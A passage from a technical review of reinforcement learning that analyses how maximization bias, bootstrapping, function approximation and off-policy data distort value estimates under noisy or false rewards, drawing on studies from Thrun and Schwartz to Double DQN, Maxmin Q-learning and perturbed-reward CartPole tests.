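Thrun and Schwartz showed how such an excess can ruin a policy. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the last move is worth 1 and the move before it is worth γ, so values should rise as the agent nears the goal. With the maximal excess, the earlier move gets a value of γ(1 + k). If k is larger than (1 − γ)/γ, or 1/99 at γ = 0.99, this value exceeds 1 and the state further from the goal looks better. A constant sensor bias of the same size made the docking robot drive around forever. In the goal task, with 18 equally good actions, zero-mean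 errors of up to about 0.0113 are enough to make the more distant state look better.

Long paths require accurate value estimates even if the overestimation occurs only once, because discounting makes the values of neighbouring states far from the goal nearly equal. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that errors must stay below 0.0094 for a path of 60 steps with five actions, whatever the discount factor.

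They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle. It could make five movements and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Their best function approximator learned the task at lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. With another approximator, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The noise came from the approximators, not the rewards. The failure at 0.98 is weaker evidence of overestimation than these impossibly high values, because a higher discount factor can make learning harder for other reasons too.

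Thrun and Schwartz expected that including more observed rewards in the target would reduce overestimation, because those rewards would replace overestimated values. This is an early argument that bootstrapping amplifies noise, and it implies that Monte Carlo returns should lead to the least overestimation.

### How slowly it fades

In a table with shrinking step sizes and unlimited data, the noise in every estimate averages out, and the excess disappears with it. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound on how long this takes in a small example much like the textbook's. After N normally distributed rewards for each of k actions, with standard deviation σ, the bias in the preceding state is at least

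γσ √(log k) / √(πN log 2)

For ten actions, σ = 1, N = 100 and γ close to 1, this gives about 0.10, while the actual value is 0.15. Reducing the bias tenfold takes a hundred times as many rewards.

Overestimation can last far longer if a state leads back to itself. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied tabular Q-learning to roulette, with 170 possible bets of $1 and an option to walk away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. The randomness comes from the game rather than a faulty sensor, but it affects the updates in the same way as zero-mean noise. All bets lead back to the same state, and γ is 0.95. After 100,000 updates of every action with step size 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67.

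Recovery is slow because when every bet's value is too high by x, the target is too high by 0.95x, so the nth update removes only 0.05x/n. The excess shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.05, and halving it takes about a million times as many updates. Step sizes that shrink more slowly, as 1/n^0.8, brought the values down to about $9.60 in the same number of updates. The average Monte Carlo return from betting forever is a loss of about $1.05, so a learner using those returns would not estimate a profit of $22.

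With a constant step size, the excess may never disappear, because the latest rewards always keep a fixed weight. At α = 0.1, the noise in each of B's ten estimates settles at a standard deviation of 0.23. If the learner keeps trying all ten actions equally often, the largest estimate stays 0.35 too high on average, so going left appears to be worth 0.25 when its true value is −0.1. The agent in the textbook's simulation does better because it mostly repeats the action that looks best, so it corrects inflated estimates sooner than other estimates.

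Some overestimation also remains with a fixed dataset, because the number of rewards per action stops growing. It also remains when a neural network's fitting errors do not shrink to zero, even if the rewards are perfect.

### Separate estimates for choosing and evaluating

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables and uses each experience to update one of them, chosen at random. To update the first table, it finds the action with the largest value in that table but uses the second table's value for that action. In state B, a run of lucky rewards may give one action the largest value in the first table, but the second table is updated from different rewards. Its error for that action averages zero, so the target for going left averages the correct −0.1. In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

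van Hasselt and colleagues brought the idea to DQN. They first proved that the source of the errors doesn't matter. If the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The errors can come from noisy rewards or from the network, and they need not be independent.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect in Atari games by regularly pausing training for evaluation runs of 125,000 steps and averaging the network's largest action value over the states it visited. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return it collected from each visited state. Without bias, the average estimate should end up close to the average return. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Pong the excess was slight, and DQN still played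 optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates climbed so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the estimates rose.

Their modified algorithm, Double DQN, needs no extra network. The current network, with parameters θ, chooses the action, and the older copy that DQN already keeps, with parameters θ⁻, supplies its value:

target = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

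Here argmax means the action with the largest value. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns its policies collected, and its scores were higher overall. On the scale below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

| Score across 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median, normal starts | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Mean, normal starts | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Median, starts from human play | 47.5% | 88.4% |
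| Mean, starts from human play | 122.0% | 273.1% |

The gains were uneven. Road Runner's score rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede's fell from 63% to 21% and Atlantis's from 452% to 321%. Since only the target changed, the improvement is good evidence that the maximum was harming DQN's policies in many games. But the games are deterministic and their rewards were clean, so the results don't measure how much reward noise contributes.

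Double DQN may also protect less well against false rewards than against fitting errors. The two tables in Double Q-learning learn from separate experiences, whereas Double DQN's two networks are copies of the same network from different times. New transitions replace at most 1% of the replay buffer between refreshes of the older copy, so a false reward that has inflated an action's value in one network has probably inflated it in the other. Even without false rewards, the networks are not fully separate, because they are identical just after each refresh. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy for maximization bias, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Double DQN still depends on the quality of the target.

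### Noisy rewards in Mountain Car

*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports a more direct test in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must reach a goal on a hill. The reward is normally −1 per step, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps. Lan and colleagues replaced this reward with a random one that has a mean of −1 and a variance they could raise, and set γ = 1.

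They compared Q-learning, Double Q-learning, Averaged Q-learning, and their own Maxmin Q-learning. Averaged Q-learning averages several recent versions of the estimates before taking the maximum. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N separate estimates for every action, takes the smallest for each action, and then picks the largest of these minimums. All four learners used tile coding, a simple form of function approximation that divides the state space into overlapping cells. Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes in each of 100 runs, with the best of five step sizes chosen separately for each variance.

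With little noise, Q-learning, Double Q-learning, Averaged Q-learning and Maxmin Q-learning performed about equally well. As the noise variance rose, the first three became much less stable than Maxmin Q-learning. At a variance of 50, Q-learning and Averaged Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still took more than 400 steps after many episodes.

Overestimation could explain the failures of Q-learning. At γ = 1, overestimates propagate back through the states without being discounted. If the maximum adds more than 1 per backup, it outweighs the penalty of 1 for each step, and a longer route can look better than a shorter one.

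But overestimation probably isn't the whole explanation, since Double Q-learning also became unstable. The minimum in Maxmin Q-learning can reduce the variance of the estimates as well as their bias, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits. It also doesn't include a learner without bootstrapping. Such a learner might also have done badly, because at a variance of 50 the noise in the total reward of a 200-step episode has a standard deviation of 100. The experiment shows that how a learner handles the maximum matters a great deal under noisy rewards, but it doesn't measure how much bootstrapping amplifies the noise.

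### When the correction goes too far

Double Q-learning is unbiased when all actions are equally good, as in state B. If their values differ, the action chosen with one table will sometimes be a worse one, and the target will use the other table's lower value for it. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise leads to the wrong choice a fifth of the time. The next-state value in the target then averages 0.8 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proved in 2010 that the double estimate can be too low, although tabular Double Q-learning still converges if the step sizes shrink suitably.

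If errors persist, underestimation can sustain itself. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show this with a two-state task in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Every backup adds an error between −1 and 1 to each estimate.

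Suppose the learner values the first state at 100.162. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162, or about 100.26, and leaving 100. This gap is small compared with the errors, so the learner chooses to stay only 62% of the time. The average of the two values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each, is again 100.162, so the estimate does not tend to rise towards 110. The correct value of 110 is also stable, so the learner's final estimate can depend on its initial one. The errors in this example are fitting errors that recur at every backup; noisy rewards averaged in a table would not trap the learner permanently.

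Using several estimates makes the bias adjustable. Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, with 18 equally good actions and γ = 0.99, Lan and colleagues' formula gives an average bias of 0.89c for a single estimate, 0.13c for Maxmin Q-learning with four estimates and −0.02c with five. As the number of estimates grows, the bias approaches −0.99c. In practice, dividing the data among more estimates also makes each one noisier. Averaging the estimates, by contrast, can't remove the bias completely, because an average of overestimates is still too high. Wei, Zhang and colleagues report in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Reinforcement Learning via Quasi-median Operation* that Maxmin Q-learning and TD3, a method for continuous actions that uses the lower of two estimates, can both underestimate.

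The best amount of correction depends on where the noise is. Lan and colleagues ran a version of the textbook example with eight actions in B and rewards that vary by up to 1 around their mean. When the mean reward was −0.1, Double Q-learning found the right policy fastest. When it was +0.1, so that going left was correct, Q-learning was fastest and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Overestimation helped in the second case because it encouraged the agent to explore a noisy region that was also good.

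Döring and colleagues combined both difficulties in a small grid world, with a region of low but highly random rewards and a false goal elsewhere. Q-learning overestimated the actions leading into the noisy region and spent much of its time there, while Double Q-learning underestimated values. Their method, ADDQ, estimates the spread of returns for each action and shifts the target towards Double Q-learning's where that spread is relatively large. ADDQ had a much smaller total bias than either of the other methods. They also tested it with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots, where it was more stable than the corresponding versions of Q-learning and Double Q-learning. But those environments are essentially deterministic, so the noise in the deep tests came mainly from the networks.

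## What function approximation does to a propagated error

When each state has its own table entry, a fixed set of reward errors distorts the values of a bootstrapped learner as much as those of a Monte Carlo learner evaluating the same policy. When states share parameters, updating one state's value also changes others, including values used in later targets. Bootstrapping can then make a reward error much larger than it would be under Monte Carlo learning, though in some cases it removes the error.

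### Linear features and a fixed policy

The simplest approximator describes each state by a short list of numbers, its features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. For the robot, the features might be its battery charge and the dust left on the floor. The learner adjusts only the weights. With 1,000 states and ten weights, it can't represent most value functions, so it uses the nearest one it can represent. The operation that finds this function is called a projection, Π. "Nearest" means the smallest average squared error, counting each state in proportion to how often the learner trains on it.

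Suppose the policy is fixed, so there is no maximum in the target. Let e list the error in the mean reward of each state, and let P be the transition matrix, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Px is then the average of x over the next states. A Monte Carlo learner adds up the reward errors along the path, which gives e + γPe + γ²P²e + … = (I − γP)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix. It then fits its weights to the result, so its value error is

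Π(I − γP)⁻¹e

For the bootstrapped learner, let x be the value error once it settles. Each target contains the state's own reward error plus γ times the value error of the next state, and the learner projects these targets, so

x = Π(e + γPx), and so x = (I − γΠP)⁻¹Πe

The Monte Carlo learner adds up all the errors and projects once, while the bootstrapped learner projects again at every step back. The two formulas agree in a table, where projection changes nothing, and whenever the features can represent the accumulated error exactly. The features can do this for the badly zeroed dust sensor if one of them is a constant.

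### What on-policy data guarantee

Training is on-policy if the learner trains on each state as often as the policy visits it in the long run. The size of the bootstrapped error then has a simple limit. Measure errors by their root mean square, with the same weights as the projection. Projection can't increase this size, and neither can averaging over next states, because the next states are distributed like the current ones. Each step back therefore passes on at most γ times the error, and

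‖x‖ ≤ ‖Πe‖ + γ‖x‖, and so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Πe‖/(1 − γ)

This bound has the same form as the tabular one, but it depends on the projected reward error, which can be much smaller than the full error. Suppose the learner trains equally on 1,000 states, and the errors in their mean rewards are independent, with standard deviation σ. Ten features can fit only a small part of this noise. The root mean square of Πe is about σ√(10/1000) = 0.1σ, so the bound at γ = 0.99 falls from 100σ to 10σ. Monte Carlo regression also averages out noise when it projects, but only after the errors have added up along the path.

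The bound does not determine which learner ends up with the smaller error. Suppose the robot alternates forever between two rooms described by a single feature, which is 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. With weight w, the estimated values are w and 2w. Let γ = 0.9, and let the sensor misread each room by a fixed amount.

| Reward error in rooms 1 and 2 | Value errors, Monte Carlo | Value errors, bootstrapped |
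|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 2.84 and 5.68 | 0 and 0 |
| +2.9 and −2.8 | 0 and 0 | −1.93 and −3.86 |

In the first row, the reward errors cancel when weighted by the feature (1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0), so Πe is zero and the errors don't affect the bootstrapped learner. The accumulated errors of 5.79 and 4.21 do not cancel, and the Monte Carlo learner fits them. In the second row, the accumulated errors are 2 and −1, so they cancel instead. So even with on-policy data, amplification can be positive or negative, depending on how the reward errors align with the features.

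### Filtering by feature

In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) studied TD(0), the one-step bootstrapped method for evaluating a fixed policy, in this on-policy setting with arbitrary contamination. They proved that the learner's weights converge to (1 − ε) times the correct weights plus ε times the weights it would learn from the false rewards alone. An adversary who chooses those rewards can therefore move the weights anywhere. With ε = 0.001, shifting them by a given amount requires false rewards about a thousand times larger than it would with full control. Monte Carlo regression is also linear in the rewards, so an adversary could move its weights anywhere too. As in the tabular case, the vulnerability therefore does not come from bootstrapping.

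Their remedy, Robust-TD, can filter rewards even if the learner never sees the same state twice, whereas a filter for tables needs repeated visits. Rewards enter the average linear update only through their products with the features, so the learner can filter one stream of products per feature. It keeps only samples far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, divides them into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages. A false reward can distort the average of its own bucket but has little effect on the median. As in their filter for tables, the learner replaces an implausibly large result with zero.

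The remaining error depends on ε and γ as it does in the tabular case, and again no estimator can avoid it. The upper bound also grows when some combination of features is rare in the training data. Maity and Mitra acknowledge in their later work on Q-learning that the guarantee requires known limits on the means and variances of the rewards. It also requires fixed features, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns.

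### Off-policy data

The on-policy bound fails in off-policy learning, where the learner trains on some states more or less often than the policy reaches them. A projection limits the error only where there are training data. If the next state is rarely in the data, its value is mostly extrapolated, and its error can be larger than the errors that training has corrected. If extrapolation increases the error by more than a factor of 1/γ, discounting no longer offsets the increase, and the error grows with every backup.

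The simplest illustration is a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses. State 1 has feature 1 and leads to state 2, which has feature 2 and leads only to itself. With a single weight w, the estimated values are w and 2w. All true rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the learner trains only on state 1, where the reward sensor reads e too high.

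The Monte Carlo return from state 1 is e, since all later rewards are zero, and the learner settles at w = e. The bootstrapped target is e + γ · 2w. Setting this equal to the estimate gives

w = e + 2γw, and so w = e/(1 − 2γ)

| Discount factor γ | Value error in state 1, Monte Carlo | Value error in state 1, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | e | 2e |
| 0.40 | e | 5e |
| 0.45 | e | 10e |
| 0.49 | e | 50e |
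| 0.50 or more | e | grows without limit |

Both learners have the same features, data and false reward, and there is no maximum to inflate the target, so the tenfold difference between them at γ = 0.45 is amplification caused by bootstrapping. It can't be accumulation, because only one reward is wrong and the effective horizon is only 1.8 steps. When the bootstrapping learner raises state 1's value, the shared weight raises state 2's value by twice as much, and the next target for state 1 includes this increase.

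At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by nearly 10% per update and doubles about every seven updates. A single false reading is enough to start this growth, but so is any nonzero initial weight. A reward error may therefore trigger this kind of divergence, but it does not drive the growth.

Training on state 2 as well limits the growth, because that state's target, γ · 2w, pulls the weight towards zero. If the learner trains on both states equally often, the weight still diverges for γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, the weight converges only with at least 25 updates at state 2 for each update at state 1. With exactly 25, it settles at 50e, so stable values can still be very sensitive to a false reward.

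Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a target network slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it when γ is above 0.5. Between refreshes, the learner fits w to e + 2γw⁻, where w⁻ is the older weight, so each refresh multiplies the old error by 2γ. A more flexible approximator may do better. When they added a second parameter u, making the two state values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and trained on both states equally often, the estimates first grew and then converged to the correct value of zero.

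### How often DQN's values become impossible

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. DQN has all three. Its learning is off-policy because its replay buffer contains actions chosen by many older policies.

To test how often the triad causes divergence in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They combined four ways of computing the target, returns of 1, 3 or 10 steps, four network sizes and seven forms of replay, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on every game, which gave more than 57,000 training runs of about 20 million frames each. With rewards clipped as in the original DQN and γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude, so they counted a run as soft-diverging if any of its estimates did.

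No run's estimates grew without bound, but many runs soft-diverged. Q-learning without a target network soft-diverged in 61% of runs, and the rate was 33% when the learner chose the next action with the older network and evaluated it with the current one. Learning was most stable when the target took its values from the older network, as in Double DQN, which soft-diverged in about 10% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million early in training and later returned to the possible range, much like those in the two-state example with the second parameter.

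For Q-learning without a target network, 94% of runs soft-diverged with one-step returns, but only 21% did with ten-step returns. A ten-step return at γ = 0.99 still relies heavily on the learner's own estimate, but the two-state example suggests why it could help so much. If state 2's feature is f instead of 2, each n-step backup multiplies the error by fγⁿ. One-step targets are then stable only for f below 1.01, while ten-step targets are stable for f up to about 1.11. Successive screens of a game look alike, so a network may well extrapolate from one to the next with factors close to 1. In that range, a small reduction in bootstrapping could determine whether the error grows or shrinks.

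The remaining two factors were network size and prioritization, which replays transitions with large errors more often and so makes the data more off-policy. With stronger prioritization, soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with Double DQN's target. Q-learning also soft-diverged more often with larger networks, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can keep states apart. The larger networks still achieved the best scores.

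Unrealistic values correlated with low scores across settings, but this doesn't prove one caused the other. Ten-step returns, for example, also spread rewards back faster, which could raise scores by itself. Some runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of the actions was still roughly right. The limit of 100 also catches only extreme errors. In a game where realistic values are around 5, a learner could overestimate tenfold and still count as stable.

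### A closer comparison on small tasks

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, came closer to isolating bootstrapping. They used eight tasks small enough to compute the true Q-function, including grid worlds and a discretized Mountain Car. To remove sampling noise, they computed the bootstrapped target exactly for every state-action pair, fitted a two-layer network to all the targets, and repeated the process. They then compared the result with the same network's best fit to the true Q-function. The best fit has no bootstrapping error, so the gap between the two fits shows how much error bootstrapping adds to that caused by the network's limits.

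Small networks often ended up far from the best fit, while larger networks came much closer. Fu and colleagues suggest that a bootstrapped learner must represent every intermediate Q-function on the way to the solution, not just the final one. A small network that could represent the final Q-function may therefore fail to reach it. Fu and colleagues observed divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation.

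This seems to conflict with the Atari results, where larger networks soft-diverged more often. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Fu and colleagues trained on every state-action pair, so their networks never had to extrapolate to a missing one, and they held the targets fixed during each fit, as a target network does. Q-learning in the Atari study had neither full coverage nor fixed targets. With Double DQN's target, which uses an older network, the Atari soft-divergence rate hardly depended on network size.

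The two studies also disagree about prioritization. In the exact setting, prioritization was among the best ways to weight the data, but on Atari, strong prioritization led to worse values and scores. Coverage may explain this disagreement too, because Fu and colleagues changed how much each state counted but never left any state out.

### Errors that more visits do not correct

A learner that observes true values can correct its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it takes that action more often, sees the result and lowers the estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback and argue that bootstrapped learners often lack it. The error in one state's value may come from a later state that the agent seldom visits. More visits to the earlier state then only fit its value more closely to the wrong target.

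They illustrate this with a tree of seven states in which only the last states give rewards. Every run starts at the root, so the agent trains most on the root and least on each of the last states, where the targets are correct. Some states also share features, so fitting the root to a wrong target can corrupt values elsewhere that were already right. Updating the last states first and working backwards avoids most of these errors.

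Kumar and colleagues also prove that there are larger trees of this kind, with 2^H states, on which Q-learning needs a number of fitting rounds proportional to at least γ^(−H), even if the features can represent the true Q-function almost perfectly. The bound is exponential in H, but its base, 1/γ, is close to 1 in most deep reinforcement learning. At γ = 0.99, γ^(−H) is only 2.7 for H = 100, but about 23,000 for H = 1,000. The bound is a serious obstacle only when the task is much longer than the effective horizon.

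A small experiment compared a bootstrapped learner with one that learned from true values. For long stretches of training, the bootstrapped learner's errors tended to increase at the states its policy visited most. With true values, errors at those states fell until about the 25th round and then stayed roughly level. This shows the disadvantage of bootstrapping relative to learning from perfect targets. A Monte Carlo learner with noisy or false rewards would not have perfect targets either, so its advantage over a bootstrapped learner could be much smaller.

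The DisCor algorithm estimates how wrong each target is likely to be and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. The estimate Δ for a state-action pair is the size of the current fitting error plus γ times Δ for the next pair, so it accumulates along the path just as value errors do. On ten robot manipulation tasks learned together, the same learner made progress on seven with this weighting and three without it.

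Reward noise could inflate this estimate. The fitting error that enters Δ is the difference between the current value and a sampled target, so a noisy reward makes it large even if the value is exactly right. DisCor would then give less weight to transitions that lead to noisy but well-estimated states. This might still help, because values near noisy rewards tend to be less reliable, but the algorithm can't separate reward noise from real error in the value.

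Corrective feedback cannot fix a lasting reward bias, because each new visit returns the same biased reward. A lack of feedback matters for false rewards that are temporary or rare, because the errors they cause in the values of earlier states last until the agent returns to the state where the false reward occurred and corrects its value.

### Long horizons

Fitting errors can add up over more steps in a longer task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has H states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action, chosen at random when the lock is created, moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. With γ = 1, the true value of a state under the best policy depends only on the number of steps remaining.

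Park and colleagues trained one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on fixed datasets, for locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions have the same correct Q-function, but in the longest lock (H = 4,096), an estimate at the start depends on about 4,096 successive backups in the one-step version and 64 in the 64-step version. To make the comparison fair, they built one dataset that evenly covered single steps and another that covered 64-step segments, trained each version on both, and kept its better result.

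As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. If every backup adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the value at the start of the longest lock is wrong by about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. In both cases each estimate differs from its own target by only 0.01, so someone who monitors only the training loss would not notice the difference.

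Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a 2026 blog post, likewise reports that errors in smaller chain tasks become larger and more volatile as the chain grows from 2 to 32 steps, although with only one run per length.

Park and colleagues also used four simulated robot tasks with datasets of up to a billion transitions, such as moving eight cubes into place or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the cubes. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters was not enough. Switching that method to multi-step returns, with the same network and objective, improved its results on many of the tasks.

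Long tasks are also hard for reasons unrelated to value errors, so failing at one isn't by itself evidence that bootstrapping caused the failure. On the cube task, methods scored above zero only with a policy that first chose an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. One method with this kind of policy improved results on some tasks even though it only imitated the data and learned no values.

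Shortening the horizon can discard information that the learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Suppose two routes bring the same rewards for 64 steps, but only one then leads to the goal. A learner that uses only the rewards from those 64 steps can't tell which route is better. A 64-step return that ends with a bootstrapped estimate can still reflect the difference, so in such a task the estimate is useful even though it is also a source of error.

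### When a reward feeds its own target

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts with a positive reward. When an action brings a reward, the network raises that action's value on the current screen. Because the network generalizes, it also raises the action's value on the next screen, which is similar. The other actions have separate outputs, so the update does not directly raise their values. The maximum in the target is then more likely to select the rewarded action, which raises the target for the first screen again.

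If the two values rise together and the maximum always selects the same action, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 would then produce an estimate of 100. This is the two-state example with equal features, where a false reward e produces a value of e/(1 − γ). A Monte Carlo return would count the reward only once.

False rewards of opposite sign should affect the loop differently. A false +1 raises the action's value on the next screen, which makes the maximum more likely to select that action. A false −1 lowers that value, so the maximum can then select another action, which breaks the loop. If Chen and colleagues are right about the mechanism, symmetric reward errors could therefore make values too high on average, in addition to the usual maximization bias.

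Evidence from the game Alien that this feedback loop occurs in practice is limited. The network's best next action was often the same as the action just taken. With 18 actions and batches of 32 transitions, chance alone would give fewer than two matches per batch, and the count was consistently higher. But the best action often really is the same on two successive screens, for example when the player is running down a corridor, so a high count doesn't prove that the loop exists.

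They also removed the loop by forbidding the target to use the same action again after a positive reward. This clearly improved the score in Alien. In Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout it made little difference, and the unrestricted version sometimes did slightly better. Both versions kept the method's other safeguards, including an upper limit on the targets, which may have limited how much the loop could grow. Forbidding an action can also make a target too low when that action is the best one. The experiment is consistent with a harmful loop in one of the four games, but it doesn't show how much the loop would magnify a false reward in an ordinary DQN.

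### From clean rewards to false ones

The main experiments on Atari, the small tasks, the combination lock and the feedback loop did not corrupt the rewards, so what they imply about reward errors depends on how a network responds to those errors.

With linear features and a fixed policy, the effect of a reward error has an exact formula. The learned values are (I − γΠP)⁻¹ΠR for mean rewards R, so an error e in those rewards changes the values by (I − γΠP)⁻¹Πe. A learner that magnifies the effect of a true reward therefore magnifies the effect of a false reward in the same state by the same factor. This magnification depends on the features, the data and the discount factor γ, and tests with clean rewards can reveal it.

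A deep network offers no such guarantee, because a false reward can also change its features, its policy and the data it collects. It still seems reasonable to expect more amplification in the settings that were unstable on clean rewards, such as one-step targets without a target network or with strong prioritization. The soft-divergence rates do not measure how much more, because values that grow from the initial weights can pass 100 with hardly any contribution from the rewards, and a network whose values stay in range may still be highly sensitive to a false reward.

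On the combination lock, a constant sensor bias would accumulate under any target, as it did for the badly zeroed dust sensor. A bootstrapped learner also has the fitting errors that Park and colleagues measured, even with a perfect sensor. An experimenter who ran the experiment only with the biased sensor could easily mistake these errors for amplification of the bias.

The 64-step version of DQN did better on the lock partly because the rewards it summed contained no noise. Independent zero-mean noise in each reward could shrink or even reverse the advantage of longer returns, because at γ = 1 the noise in a sum of 64 rewards has eight times the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward.

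## Noisy rewards given to learners with and without bootstrapping

Two published experiments come close to comparing learners with and without bootstrapping on the same noisy rewards. One flips the sign of some rewards in a balancing task and includes a learner that never bootstraps. The other trains nearly identical networks on bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets in a 3D game, but it changes the reward function instead of adding random errors.

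### Flipped rewards in CartPole

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, warn that accumulated errors in reinforcement learning "could amplify the reward estimation error over time". They compared how well several learners perform when some of their rewards are false, but did not measure value errors.

Wang and colleagues ran one of their main tests on CartPole, in which a simulated cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The true reward is +1 on every step, so the true score for an episode is the number of steps it lasts. An episode ends when the pole tips, the cart strays too far, or 200 steps have passed. They changed each reward to −1 with probability ω. They trained each learner for only 10,000 steps and averaged its scores over the last 30 episodes, with three runs per setting.

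Four of the learners bootstrap: Q-learning, SARSA, DQN and a dueling DQN. SARSA's target uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so it doesn't take a maximum over actions. A dueling DQN estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The paper labels it DDQN, which more often stands for Double DQN.

The cross-entropy method searches for good policy parameters without learning values. It draws many sets of parameters at random, runs the policy with each, keeps the sets that earn the highest total reward, and draws the next sets close to those.

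| Share of rewards flipped (ω) | Mean observed reward | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 170.0 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 | 98.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 134.9 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 | 28.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 56.6 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 19.2 |

The mean observed reward is (1 − ω) × 1 + ω × (−1) = 1 − 2ω. If ω is below 0.5, an extra step still brings a positive reward on average, so the best policy is still to keep the pole up. With enough data, the values learned at ω = 0.3 would all be 40% of the true ones, so the ranking of actions would not change. Monte Carlo values would shrink by the same factor.

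If ω is above 0.5, the average observed reward per step is negative, and the best policy for the observed rewards is to drop the pole as fast as possible. An agent that always pushes the cart in the same direction drops it after about ten steps, so SARSA's 12.6 and the dueling DQN's 11.8 are close to the best possible results on the reversed task. These low scores at 0.7 mean that the learners optimized the wrong objective, and they are not evidence of amplification. Q-learning may have the highest score in that row, 56.6, because it was the slowest to learn to drop the pole, rather than because it was the most robust to noise.

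### The learner that does not bootstrap

Only the scores at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3 could reveal amplification. Between these levels, the cross-entropy method lost 71% of its score, compared with 21% for Q-learning, 13% for SARSA, 10% for the dueling DQN and 7% for DQN. Taken at face value, these losses would mean that bootstrapping strongly protects a learner from noise instead of amplifying it.

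But the cross-entropy method was already far behind at ω = 0.1, with a score of 98. It needs whole episodes to test each set of parameters, and 10,000 steps are only 50 full-length episodes. The tables don't include scores on clean rewards, so they don't show how much of this gap existed without noise.

The cross-entropy method also ranks parameter sets by their noisy total rewards. Suppose one set keeps the pole up for 100 steps and another for 120. At ω = 0.3, their observed totals average 40 and 48, with standard deviations of about 9 and 10, so the worse set gets the higher total about 28% of the time, compared with about 4% at ω = 0.1. DQN updates its values from individual steps and reuses each step several times, so it can average over many more rewards. Comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of bootstrapping because they differ in many other ways.

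The scores also don't show that the maximum was a cause of the losses. Q-learning lost more than SARSA, which has no maximum in its target, but DQN, which has one, lost less than SARSA. Each score comes from only three runs, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

### Correcting the mean or reducing the noise

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose changes the rewards and leaves the learning algorithm alone. If the learner knows how often rewards flip, it can replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. Suppose the true reward is either r₊ or r₋, and these flip with probabilities e₊ and e₋. The surrogate rewards are

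after observing r₊: [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

after observing r₋: [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

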